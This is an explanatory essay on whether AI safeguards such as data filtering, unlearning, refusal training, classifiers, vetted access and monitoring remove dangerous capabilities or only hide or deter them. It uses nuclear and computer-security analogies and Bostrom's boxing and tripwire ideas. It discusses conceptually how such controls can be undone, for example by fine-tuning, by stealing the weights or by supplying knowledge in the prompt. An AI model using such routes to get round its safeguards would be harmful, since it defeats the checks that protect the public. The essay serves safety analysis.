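# Whether AI safety measures remove dangerous capabilities or only conceal and deter them

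## How removing a capability differs from concealing it and deterring its use

AI safety measures are steps that developers, companies and governments take to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing harm. Many deal with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. A developer who finds such a capability in a system can try to remove it, leave it in but make it hard to find or reach, or leave it usable and try to deter people from using it. The results can look the same from outside. When a chatbot declines to answer a question about a dangerous virus, it may not have the answer, or it may have one that a more persistent questioner could get.

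People who work on weapons control, crime prevention and computer security faced this problem long before AI developers did, and the basic distinctions are easier to see in their cases.

### Two worked cases

A capability is what someone with a given level of access, skill and money can make a system do, whether or not the system normally does it. A van that can go 90 miles an hour has that capability even if it is normally driven at 50. *Removal* eliminates the capability, so anyone who wants it must build it or learn it again. *Concealment* leaves the capability in place but hides it or blocks access to it; machine-learning papers call one form of this suppression. *Deterrence* leaves the capability usable but persuades people not to use it by making them expect failure or punishment.

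Universities and laboratories run small research reactors to produce neutrons for experiments. Many of these reactors use highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent the isotope uranium-235. *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016), a National Academies study for the US Congress, explains that a high density of this isotope allows a compact core with a strong flow of neutrons. The same density makes the fuel attractive to someone who wants to build a crude nuclear weapon.

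The operator can remove the danger by converting the reactor to fuel with less than 20 percent uranium-235. A thief who then stole the fuel would have to enrich it further before it was of much use in a bomb. Conversion is established US policy. The National Nuclear Security Administration notice *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025) reports that the Department of Energy has converted or verified the shutdown of 111 research reactors since 1978.

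The operator could instead keep the old fuel and hide its location. A thief who learned the location would find the same uranium there, and many people know it, including the staff, the inspectors and the drivers who deliver the fuel. The civilian reactors that use highly enriched fuel are already publicly known, since the National Academies and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) held a joint meeting to draw up a public list of them.

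A third option is to threaten thieves with prison. The threat doesn't change the fuel or the building. It can deter only people who know about it, believe the police will catch them and mind going to prison.

The National Academies describe guarding the material as "by definition impermanent and potentially imperfect". They prefer eliminating it, which is more effective once it is complete. In 2005 the American programme expected to convert or shut down 105 reactors by 2014, but by 2014 the list had grown to 200 reactors and the deadline had slipped to 2035. Part of the difficulty was the programme's own requirement that conversion not significantly affect a reactor's safety, performance or operations. To convert, the most powerful research reactors needed a denser low-enriched fuel that engineers were still developing. Removing a dangerous property while keeping a useful one that depends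 on it can take decades, and operators still need guards in the meantime.

The digital example is a network service, a program that waits for messages from other computers, such as an old file-sharing program. Suppose it has a flaw that lets a stranger take over the computer it runs on. If the owner uninstalls the program, the flaw goes with it, and an attacker would have to get the program installed again or find another flaw. Replacing the program with a corrected version also removes the flaw but keeps the file sharing, so it is the closer parallel to converting a reactor.

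The owner might instead move the service to an address that appears in no directory, but the program would still have the flaw and would still answer anyone who found it. The older addressing scheme, which much of the internet still uses, has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible addresses, and ordinary scanning tools can try all of them in under an hour. Hiding a service therefore protects it much less than hiding a reactor would, because a machine does the searching. How well concealment works depends on how hard it is to search, and searching can get easier while the hidden thing stays the same.

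Or the owner can post a notice that unauthorised users will face prosecution. This may well deter an employee who is merely curious, but a criminal in a country that does not extradite its citizens has little reason to heed it.

### Denial, punishment and the limits of secrecy

The distinction between deterrence and physical protection comes from Cold War strategy, especially the work of the American political scientist Glenn Snyder. In *Deterrence and Defense*, Snyder (1961) tried to bring the two ideas, which writers on strategy had kept apart, into one framework. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, quotes Snyder as saying that deterrence works on an enemy's intentions, while defence reduces the enemy's capability to do damage. In this sense, converting a reactor is a form of defence, and a prison sentence is a form of deterrence.

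In a 1959 monograph, Snyder distinguished two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial persuades an opponent that an attack will fail, while deterrence by punishment persuades the opponent that an attack will bring retaliation even if it succeeds. Snyder was writing about military strategy, where troops who could hold territory provided the denial and nuclear forces provided the punishment. The same distinction applies to a thief who stays away from a reactor because the vault looks too strong and another who stays away because he fears prison.

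Yamashita adds a simple model from the political scientist Alexander George. Deterrence is likely to succeed when the would-be attacker believes that

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the probability that the defender responds, C is the cost to the attacker, R is the damage the attacker expects from the response and B is the benefit of the attack. Suppose a thief values the uranium at 1 million dollars and puts the combined cost of the attempt and a prison term at 4 million. The two sides balance when p is 0.2. A thief who puts the chance of a response at one in ten goes ahead, since 0.4 million is less than 0.9 million. To stop that thief without improving the chance of capture, the state would have to raise the expected loss above 9 million.

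On Yamashita's account, denial usually combines a high p with a low R, and the attacker can estimate R fairly easily. Punishment combines a high R with a lower p, because a defender may hesitate to carry out a terrible threat, and R is hard to estimate. But the formula suits denial better than punishment, because it counts the benefit only when the defender does not respond. If the police arrest a thief a week after he delivers the uranium, the arrest does not undo the delivery. The condition should then be p(C + R) > B, which raises the break-even probability in the example above from 0.2 to 0.25. For someone who does not mind prison at all, only the cost of the attempt remains on the left-hand side.

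All the quantities in the model are the attacker's beliefs, so a vault that nobody has heard of may stop a thief but will not discourage one from trying. A defender who wants denial to deter therefore has to let people know how good the defences are, which also helps anyone planning to get past them. The solution is to build defences that still work when the attacker has read a description of them.

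Cryptographers adopted that standard in the nineteenth century. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The modern version, Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure when the opponent knows everything about it except the key, which should be short, random and easy to change.

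The principle allows secrecy, since an attacker who has to work out the design first loses time, which can be useful. But it also shows why relying on an unlisted address is a mistake. An address is a little like a key, but there are only about 4.3 billion to try, every legitimate user knows it, and the owner cannot withdraw it from one user without moving the service for all of them. A modern 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and its owner can replace it in a moment. The reactor's location is even harder to change than an address, because moving a reactor is impractical even after a former employee reveals where it is. Putting a capability out of sight and putting it out of reach both conceal it, but a capability behind a good key is much safer than one behind an obscure address.

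Some measures make people feel more secure without doing anything to improve their security. *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) calls these security theater. Most of its examples come from the years after the attacks of September 2001. Office buildings began to check visitors' photo IDs, though nobody had explained how having an ID made a visitor safe. National Guard troops stood in American airports with unloaded guns.

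The troops are a harder case than Schneier allows, because an unloaded rifle can deter anyone who believes it is loaded. But the effect lasts only until people learn the rifle is unloaded, so Kerckhoffs's objection applies here too. Schneier's essay treats security as both a feeling and a reality. It argues that leaders should look after the feeling by acting calmly and spend the money on investigation, intelligence and emergency response, most of which the public never sees. A measure's visibility is therefore poor evidence of its value. Any of the three kinds of measure can turn into theater, including an attempted removal that failed, and finding out requires evidence about what an attacker can still do.

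### Missiles without targets

The United States and Russia provided an unusually clear example on January 14, 1994, when Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that they would direct the "detargeting" of their strategic nuclear missiles by May 30. The *Moscow Declaration* (1994), in the Public Papers of the Presidents, describes this as the first time in nearly half a century that the two countries would not run their nuclear forces day to day on the presumption that they were adversaries.

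Detargeting changed a setting inside the missiles. *Mutual Detargeting*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the American Trident I, Trident II and Peacekeeper missiles no longer contained any targeting information. The older Minuteman III had a computer that needed a constant reference for alignment, so its operators set it to areas of open ocean. The warheads, rockets, crews and launch systems stayed where they were.

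FAS estimates that re-aiming the missiles takes "seconds to minutes". The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reported a consensus among military experts that crews could retarget most modern strategic missiles in minutes if not seconds. In January 1995, Colonel General Igor Sergeyev, commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, said on American television that crews could retarget and launch the missiles from the room where he was being interviewed, most of them "in a matter of minutes" (Waller, 1997, *Russian nuclear missile de-targeting and the presidential narrative*). Sergeyev had reasons to sound formidable, but his figure matches the American one.

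By the definitions above, detargeting was a weak form of concealment, because the ability to destroy a city remained and using it took only one quick extra step. A later FAS commentary, *Russian Reactions to Minimal Deterrence Study*, calls the agreement symbolic and points out that both countries kept drawing up detailed strike plans against each other, with close to 2,000 warheads ready to launch within minutes. No one could check compliance, either. The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting* noted in 1994 that neither side had allowed outside observers to confirm the new settings.

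The agreement was easier to defend as protection against accidents. If a missile was launched by mistake, or if a government lost control of one, it would be better for it to be aimed at the sea. The Moscow Times and other defenders of the agreement accepted this argument, but Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command and control at the Brookings Institution, did not. According to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) Detargeting' Pledge* (1997), Blair held that a Russian missile launched by accident would automatically revert to its previous target. If he was right, the Russian half of the agreement gave no protection even in the one situation where it seemed useful. Outsiders could not settle the point because it depended on the software in Russian missiles.

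No change of setting could prevent another kind of mistake, in which leaders wrongly decide within minutes that they are under attack and order a deliberate launch, with targets. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997), in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, drew up a timeline from the events of January 25, 1995, almost eight months after the detargeting deadline, when a scientific rocket rose from off the coast of Norway and Russian officials began to assess the danger. Blair and colleagues wanted to end the practice of keeping missiles constantly ready to fire, to lengthen the time between the decision and the launch.

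Dismantling a warhead is harder to reverse than re-aiming a missile. At the same summit in January 1994, Ukraine, which had inherited part of the Soviet arsenal, agreed to give up its warheads. Deseret News' *3-Way Pact Sets Stage for Ukraine Disarmament* reported a commitment to deliver at least 200 of them within ten months and the rest within seven years, with their uranium converted for civilian use and sold. To rearm, Ukraine would have had to obtain new weapons-grade material and build new warheads, which would have taken years and been very hard to hide. The same report described the re-aiming of missiles as largely symbolic.

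Removing a capability can be confused with changing a setting that leaves it intact. In Paris in May 1997, Russian President Boris Yeltsin unexpectedly announced that Moscow would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at members of NATO. His aides quickly explained that Russia would only stop aiming the missiles at those countries, the Arms Control Association reported.

### Where the categories run together

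Few measures fit only one category. The same guards at a reactor can physically stop a thief or deter one by making the attempt look hopeless or likely to end in arrest. Snyder wrote, in a passage that Yamashita quotes, that no absolutely sharp line divides punishment from denial. Removal can also deter, because a thief who knows that a reactor has changed its fuel has no reason to come.

A capability removed from one place or owner can still exist elsewhere. In May 2026, Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026) reported that a joint team had taken the last 13.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Venezuela's RV-1 reactor, which had been idle since the early 1990s. The uranium went by ship to the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where technicians were to process it for reuse. The Department of Energy (2025), in its budget request for 2026,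 calls the aim of such work "permanent threat reduction". That is a fair description for Venezuela, because a thief there can no longer steal the uranium. But until technicians diluted it, the threat to the world as a whole was reduced only by better guards.

The same is true of the conversion programme as a whole. The National Academies put civilian stocks of highly enriched uranium at slightly more than 60 tons and military stocks at 20 times as much, so if every research reactor in the world switched fuel tomorrow, about 1,200 tons would remain in military hands. The Academies respond that the risk depends on whether any single bomb's worth is vulnerable to theft, not on the total, and that small civilian sites often have weaker protection than military ones. That is a sound reason to start with the reactors, but it supports only the narrower claim that conversion removes the capability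 from the places where thieves are most likely to look for it.

Deciding whether a capability has been removed also requires deciding how much of it has to go. The US Atomic Energy Commission set the 20 percent enrichment line for uranium in 1954, but the amount of uranium needed for a weapon rises smoothly as enrichment falls, with no sudden step at 20 percent. The Academies defend the line on the ground that research reactors make more plutonium as enrichment falls, so a level of about 20 percent minimizes the combined danger from uranium and plutonium. They also concede that anyone with the equipment can further enrich material below the line. Conversion therefore comes close to removing the capability for a thief without an enrichment plant, but only briefly delays a government that has one.

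It is disputed whether converting reactors to lower-enriched fuel removes the capability to make a weapon. Much of the new fuel is high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 5 and 20 percent. The Kyoto reactor in NNSA's announcement switched to it, and Fox News' *US removes all enriched uranium from Venezuela reactor* quotes the agency as saying that the Venezuelan uranium will become HALEU too. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024) describes a June 2024 article in the journal *Science*, in which five researchers argued that HALEU can be used in a nuclear weapon without further enrichment. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, replied that making a working explosive from it would be highly complex, and impossible with certain types of fuel. Hruby (2025), in *NNSA Administrator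 Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*, took neither side, saying that enrichment, quantity and the form of the fuel all affect the risk, and that the agency was preparing to commission a further study from the National Academies. Both sides accept that a weapon is harder to make from HALEU than from weapons-grade uranium, but they disagree about how much harder, and therefore about whether conversion removed the capability or only made it more difficult to use.

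One way to judge a borderline case is to imagine an opponent and strengthen that person step by step. If the opponent fears nothing, the threat of punishment has no effect. If the opponent also knows everything about the measure except a properly chosen key, an unlisted address offers no protection. If this opponent would still have to build what is missing from scratch, the measure removed the capability for that person. If a short task would be enough, such as typing in a set of coordinates, the measure never removed the capability. Most real measures fall somewhere between these two cases, so the effort needed to restore a capability is a better guide than the measure's label.

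### What a language model holds, and who can get at it

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one of the likely ones, and repeats. Chatbots work this way, as do AI agents that write software or operate a computer for a user.

The calculation uses *weights*, the numbers inside a model that hold what it has learned. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk drive.

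*Pretraining* is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, about 15 trillion tokens of text for Llama 3.1. The weights start as random numbers. The training program gives the model a passage and compares its prediction for each next token with the actual one. The error is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual token, so it is about 0.69 if p was 0.5 and about 4.6 if p was 0.01. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error and moves on to the next batch of text. Predicting a chemistry textbook well takes some knowledge of chemistry, so the model acquires it, along with grammar, history, computer code and whatever else the data contained.

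Nobody decides which of a model's weights will hold which piece of knowledge. A given fact is usually spread over many weights, and each weight helps store many facts. A model therefore has no file on virology to delete, whereas a computer program can be uninstalled because its files are in a known place on the disk. Researchers can trace some of a model's internal workings, but not yet well enough to identify everything it knows.

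*Fine-tuning* is further training that changes a pretrained model's weights, usually with a very small fraction of the computing used in pretraining. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and keeps to certain rules, by training it on sample conversations or on people's ratings of its answers. Fine-tuning can greatly change how a model behaves while leaving most of what it learned in pretraining intact. A model that stops answering questions on a subject after fine-tuning may therefore still have the knowledge to answer them.

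How much an outsider can do with a model's weights depends on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an *open-weight* model. Users can fine-tune it as they please and leave out any filtering program the developer supplied with it, and the developer cannot recall their copies. A *hosted* model stays on the developer's servers, and people use it by sending text through the developer's service and getting text back. The developer can screen both, keep records, close accounts and replace the model quickly. However, some developers let paying customers fine-tune a hosted model within limits, and a thief who copied its weights could use them as freely as those of an open-weight model.

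A model's capabilities therefore differ from one person to the next, even when the weights are identical. Suppose a developer puts a filter on its servers that blocks every answer about nerve agents. A customer would have to find a way past the filter, but someone running a copy of the weights at home would not.

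## Sorting the safety measures used on AI models

Developers can intervene at many points between collecting a model's training data and delivering its answer to a user. The main measures appear below in roughly the order they act. Some change the data, some change the weights, and others affect only the text that reaches a user or the user's reasons for asking. Developers often use the same words for quite different measures, so it helps to check how a measure works before accepting its label.

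### Keeping the material out

*Data filtering* takes material on a dangerous subject out of the training data before training begins. A developer can drop documents that contain certain keywords, or train a separate program to score each document and discard those above a threshold. Pretraining then runs as usual on what remains. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, puts filtering among the measures that aim to prevent a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge. In principle, filtering therefore counts as removal. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that if the knowledge was absent from pretraining, someone has to supply it later, either through further training or in the prompt (the text a user sends).

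Whether filtering training data removes a dangerous capability depends in practice on how much the filter misses. Suppose a billion documents include 100,000 dangerous ones, and a filter catches 99 percent of those while wrongly discarding 1 percent of the rest. The model still trains on 1,000 dangerous documents and loses about 10 million harmless ones. A stricter threshold would miss fewer dangerous documents but discard even more harmless ones. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) argues that filtering has to find almost every document that contributes to a capability, and that tracing a capability to the documents behind it is still an open research problem. If the capability survives, the developer has to adjust the data and train again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*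 (2026) calls work on pretraining data a powerful method of control, but also expensive, error-prone and slow to give results.

Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data leaves related subjects in. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of data on biological sequences and pathogens, which helps a model assist with vaccines but could also help someone modify a pathogen. A model may also work out something dangerous by combining documents that are harmless on their own.

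A newer approach lets the model learn the dangerous material but tries to confine it to a part that the developer can remove. Siddiqui and colleagues cite two versions, called gradient routing and selective gradient masking. Before pretraining, the developer reserves some of the weights and labels dangerous passages. The training program adjusts only the reserved weights on labelled passages, and it uses the other passages to train the rest of the model. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The developer hopes that what the model learns from unlabelled dangerous passages will also be stored mostly in the reserved weights, because those weights already help to predict similar text.

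If the developer deletes the weights reserved for dangerous knowledge from every copy of the model, that knowledge is removed, except for whatever leaked into the other weights. But part of the method's appeal is that the developer could keep the complete version for approved customers. In that case, other users can't reach the knowledge, but a thief who copied the complete version would have all of it.

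### Trying to take it out afterwards

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. The developer prepares a "forget set" of text on the unwanted subject and a "retain set" of text on everything the model should still handle well. In one simple version, the training program adjusts the weights to reduce

E_retain − λE_forget

where the two E's are the model's average prediction errors on the two sets and λ is a positive number that controls how hard the program pushes against the forget set. Reducing this quantity makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text and keeps it good at the rest. The formula gives full credit for a higher error on the forget set whether the knowledge has gone or the model has only stopped producing it.

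Some other methods disturb the model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text. Others look for the particular weights behind a fact and edit them, though Siddiqui and colleagues note that such edits are local and often fail to carry over to related questions.

Supporters of unlearning have usually claimed that it removes dangerous capabilities. The interim international report on AI safety for the 2024 Seoul summit said that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities". Siddiqui and colleagues also list unlearning among the methods that promise removal, but they cite several experiments in which the supposedly erased knowledge came back. The Frontier Model Forum calls unlearning exploratory and warns that relatively modest effort may reverse it. Until a particular method has passed a test for remaining knowledge, it is safer to classify it as concealment.

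### Deletion from a database and deletion from a model

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), by a large group of computer scientists and legal scholars, is the fullest criticism of the claim that unlearning removes dangerous capabilities. It traces much of the confusion to a change in what "unlearning" means. Researchers first pursued unlearning because of privacy law. The European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data, and companies wanted a way to honour one person's request without scrapping a model trained on thousands of people's records. The aim was to remove the effect of particular training data. When generative models arrived, researchers also began to use the word for stopping certain content from appearing in a model's outputs. The paper calls these two aims removal and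 suppression, and argues that achieving one does not achieve the other.

A model's knowledge is spread over many weights, so a developer cannot find and delete one record as an administrator can in a database. The developer can instead delete the record from the training dataset and train a new model from scratch, which researchers often call the "gold standard" of unlearning. This is usually too expensive for the largest models, and it works only on separate items that somebody can identify, such as a scientific paper on designing viruses. No single record holds a general skill like synthesising a toxic molecule, which a model may assemble from patterns across many documents.

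Even after perfect deletion, the new model may still produce what the deletion was meant to prevent. Bogen and colleagues point to CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training images all had Creative Commons licences. The training set contained no unlicensed, copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, yet the model can draw something very like him because the set included people's own photographs from places such as Disney World. This is weaker evidence than it seems that models can reinvent what they never saw, since the photographs showed Mickey Mouse. It is better evidence that deciding what to delete is hard. Deleting only the official pictures would leave photographs like these in the training set, while deleting every cartoon mouse would remove many images that nobody objected to.

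Their example of a deleted phone number has a similar weakness. A model might still generate the number, but there are 10 billion possible ten-digit strings, and producing the right one doesn't help a person who cannot recognise it. High-school chemistry is a stronger example, because someone can use it to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and removing all of it from a model would be absurd. But Bogen and colleagues concede that a formula alone is not enough to make the substance. The strength of their objection therefore depends on how many steps separate the innocent material from the dangerous result. A capable model may work out a few missing steps by reasoning alone, but if many are missing, the gap could still greatly hinder an attacker.

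Users can also bring deleted information back by putting it in the prompt. If someone pastes in a chemistry paper, a model that has unlearned the subject may still be able to reason about the paper, and might give the same answer as before the unlearning.

Suppression may stop the unwanted text from appearing but leave the information in the weights, where a different prompt or further training might bring it out. Bogen and colleagues conclude that neither removal nor suppression can guarantee what a model will or won't produce, and that no technical method applied to a model can control what people do with its answers.

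A guarantee is a demanding standard, better suited to a court that has ordered a deletion than to a developer trying to make a weapon harder to build. Siddiqui and colleagues accept most of the same technical points but argue that making a capability harder to draw out is worthwhile in itself, because most realistic attackers have limited resources. The two positions are compatible, since a measure can fail to remove a capability and still be worth using. Bogen and colleagues themselves suspect that in many cases the interested parties really care about suppression. That is plausible for a hosted model, where customers deal only with outputs, but much less so for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can change what the model produces.

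### Controlling what comes out

*Refusal training* is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline certain requests. In the simplest form, the developer writes sample conversations in which the assistant refuses a harmful request and answers a harmless one, then trains the model to imitate them. In another form, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a separate "reward model" to predict which answer people would prefer. The developer then trains the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Both forms change the model's weights, but they mostly affect how the model decides to respond.

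The Frontier Model Forum says that current safety training modifies "surface-level behaviors" and leaves the underlying capabilities unchanged. Its stated aim for this group of measures is to prevent people from drawing out dangerous capabilities, which assumes that the model has them. Refusal training is therefore a form of concealment, and is presented as one. The training can also extend to harmless requests, so that a model declines ordinary medical questions.

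A *safeguard classifier* is a separate program that screens a model's inputs and outputs and blocks some of them. A developer can build one by giving a second language model a short instruction, such as to answer yes or no to whether a text is harmful. This is easy to set up, but every message then needs an extra run of a language model. The developer can instead train a smaller model, using written rules about what to allow and block, and have it check an answer while the main model is still producing it.

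The linear probe requires less computation than the other designs. It adds very little because it uses numbers that the main model already computes internally as it processes a text. The probe multiplies each number by a learned constant, adds up the results and flags the text if the total passes a threshold. The developer generally has to retrain the probe for each new version of the model.

None of these classifiers change the main model's weights. They count as concealment because they put a working capability out of the user's reach. They can also deter by denial if users come to expect that an attempt will fail. Bogen and colleagues point out that any such filter needs information about whatever it blocks. A filter that catches pictures of Spider-Man has probably learned from pictures of Spider-Man. A developer could remove a subject completely from the main model and still have information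 about it in the filter.

### Controlling who asks

*Vetted access* means giving some capabilities only to people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Developers often use it to relax other measures for these people. In the Frontier Model Forum's examples, verified medical researchers working on vaccines might get a version with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens, and safety researchers might get one with less refusal training. A developer may also release a new model in stages, first to a small group under close observation and then more widely.

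Vetting limits who can use a capability but does not change the capability itself, so it is a form of concealment. Its strength depends on how carefully the developer approves users and how well those users protect their accounts. The Frontier Model Forum suggests requiring approved users to follow good security practices so that others cannot get in through their accounts. Vetting does not conceal the capability from an approved user who turns out to be malicious, though having given the developer their name may deter them.

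*Monitoring* means recording how people use a hosted model and checking the records for signs of misuse. Automated programs flag suspicious activity, and human reviewers may look at the difficult cases. The developer can then end a session, close an account or, in severe cases, report the user to the police. Reviewers can also find patterns in old records that a classifier missed at the time. The drawback is that the developer keeps conversations that users may have wanted to be private.

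Monitoring does not stop a request by itself and works mainly through the consequences that follow. In Alexander George's terms, it raises p, the probability of a response, while *account bans* and reports to the police provide R, the damage the attacker expects from that response. If a user can open another account in a few minutes, a ban alone adds little to R, which is one reason the Frontier Model Forum recommends identity checks that make new accounts hard to obtain. A ban also works as concealment for as long as it keeps the banned user off the service, and as deterrence for everyone who hears about it. Neither monitoring nor a ban affects someone running a downloaded model at home.

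### How published groupings divide the measures

The Frontier Model Forum's report sorts measures by purpose. "Capability limitation" contains data filtering and unlearning, while "behavioral alignment" includes refusal training. "Detection and intervention" includes classifiers, ending sessions and calling the police. "Access control" includes vetting and limits on what the model can do, such as running it without a network connection. "Supporting ecosystem" covers developers' help for outside defenders, such as companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

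Siddiqui and colleagues sort safety measures by where in a model's life they apply, distinguishing a data layer, a learning layer, and a system layer that surrounds the finished model. They want to separate capability control from alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. They argue that alignment depends on context, since an answer that suits a classroom may be wrong elsewhere, while some capabilities should be off limits in every context. Their definition of capability control covers both concealing a capability ("inhibition") and removing it ("erasure"), and they treat the difference between the two as a separate matter.

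*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, sorts five practices into three levels. Pretraining data filtering and post-training techniques are at the model level, monitoring and access control are at the deployment level, and evaluation before release is at the governance level. An evaluation doesn't change the model or anyone's access to it, but it can change whether and how the developer decides to release the model.

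The three classifications differ most on where to put unlearning. The Frontier Model Forum groups it with data filtering, because both aim to limit what a model knows. Siddiqui and colleagues group it with refusal training, because both adjust a model through further training, and GovAI's "post-training techniques" is broad enough to include both. Grouping by stage is safer for judging whether a capability is gone, because grouping by aim credits a measure with what its designers hoped to achieve. None of the three has a heading for deterrence, so readers have to look for it under monitoring, intervention and access.

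The paper on censorship, which warns that governments or companies could use safety methods to suppress information, ranks the measures by how much access and effort it takes to alter them. Redoing pretraining on altered data takes the developer's whole training operation and a great deal of computing, whereas someone who controls the running service can easily change its filters. This ranking is useful for studying censorship, but it does not measure how hard a safeguard is to defeat. Someone who wants to restore one missing subject may be able to teach it to the finished model instead of repeating the pretraining.

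### What an AI can do and what it wants

An older division comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that would be far more intelligent than humans. Bostrom separated *capability control*, which limits what an AI can do, from *motivation selection*, which shapes what it wants. The philosopher John Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) explains that capability control is meant to ensure an AI poses no threat, whatever its motivations. Danaher's account for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies lists four kinds: boxing, incentive methods, stunting and tripwires.

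*Boxing* places the AI in an environment where it cannot cause harm, and *stunting* reduces its internal abilities. *Tripwires* detect an attempted escape or other violation and react to it. *Incentive methods* place the AI where it has strong reasons not to do harm.

Stunting is the closest of the four to removal, and data filtering is a present-day example. According to *Superintelligence 13*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he thought the right amount of stunting would be hard to find because the AI has to stay useful without being able to improve itself beyond human control. Boxing corresponds to concealment, since the ability remains but can't affect the outside world, and tripwires resemble monitoring with an automatic response. Refusal training is closer to motivation selection, at least if a chatbot's trained tendencies count as wants.

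Bostrom classed incentive methods as capability control, but they leave the AI able to do harm and only give it reasons not to, which is deterrence by the definitions used here. They also seem to fail Danaher's test, because a reason works only on an agent that cares about it. Bostrom partly addresses this problem by specifying "strongly convergent instrumental reasons", meaning reasons that would count for an agent with almost any final goal, much as money is useful to nearly everyone. Even so, his category mixes measures that work on an indifferent opponent with measures that don't.

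Bostrom also had a different opponent in mind, an AI that might itself turn against people. Most of the measures above are aimed at people who misuse a model, so an account ban is an incentive method that applies to the customer.

### The weights, the service or the world

Whether a measure removed a capability can depend on whether one is assessing the model's weights, the service built around them or the wider world. For example, a developer might filter virology out of a hosted model's training data and later connect the model to a web search tool. The weights would contain little virology, but the service could find a virology paper, put it in the prompt and explain it, so a customer may get much of the capability back. The papers would have been available in the wider world throughout.

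A safeguard classifier leaves everything the model learned in the weights. If it works, though, an ordinary customer can't get at the dangerous part, so for that customer the service lacks the capability. Assessing the whole service instead of the weights alone therefore makes data filtering look worse and the classifier look better. People may disagree about which measure is stronger only because some are assessing the weights and others the service.

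Another GovAI publication, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, defines capabilities by what a would-be wrongdoer can access. It divides misuse into three stages, the first of which is malicious people gaining access to a harmful capability. If a safeguard stops a company's image generator from producing pornographic fakes of real people, the paper counts it as an intervention on capabilities, even though it removes nothing from the model's weights.

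At the widest boundary, the user's own knowledge also matters. Bogen and colleagues imagine someone who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule but does not understand it. A model that explains the difficult steps, or supplies one harmless-looking detail about a chemical reaction, may give that person a capability that neither the person nor the model had alone. Other AI systems matter for the same reason. The reading-group notes on *Superintelligence 13* object that boxing and stunting may only delay the danger, because an unrestrained AI from a less careful developer could overtake the controlled one.

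The boundary to use depends on who might do harm and what they can reach. For an open-weight release, or a hosted model that a capable thief might steal, the boundary is the weights. For ordinary customers of a hosted model, it is the service, including its search tools and filters. A government that wants to know whether an attack has become less likely has to look beyond the model and the service to the wider world. Developers should therefore state the boundary when they claim to have removed a subject. Testers can check whether it is missing from the weights or out of reach for unverified customers, but they can't check a claim that it was "removed" without knowing which boundary is meant.

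The table below sorts the measures by where they act. The first four act on the model's weights, and the rest on the service that provides access to the model.

| Measure | What it changes | What it leaves untouched | What it claims | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The training data and, through it, the weights | Neighbouring knowledge and any documents the filter missed | Removal | Removal, if the filter missed little |
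| Training with a detachable part | Which weights learn the material | Knowledge that leaked into other weights | Removal | Removal if the developer deletes the part from every copy, otherwise concealment |
| Unlearning | The weights, after training | Often the knowledge itself | Removal | Concealment, until tests show otherwise |
| Refusal training | The weights, mainly how the model responds | The underlying knowledge | Concealment | Concealment |
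| Safeguard classifiers | Which inputs and outputs get through | The main model's weights | Concealment | Concealment, with some deterrence by denial |
| Vetted access | Who can reach which version | The weights, and what approved users can do | Concealment | Concealment |
| Monitoring | The user's chance of discovery | The weights and current access | Detection of misuse | Deterrence, if users know about it |
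| Account bans | One user's access and other users' incentives | The weights and everyone else's access | An end to that user's misuse | Concealment for the banned user, deterrence for others |

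## Testing whether a suppressed capability is still there

In the early 2000s, Simson Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat, two graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent less than $1,000 on 158 used disk drives from eBay and other sellers of second-hand hardware. MIT News reported that the previous owners had properly wiped only 12 of them. Of the 129 drives that still worked, 69 held recoverable files and 49 held "significant personal information", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Discarded drives create privacy concerns*. One contained a year of transactions from a cash machine in Illinois, including the account numbers.

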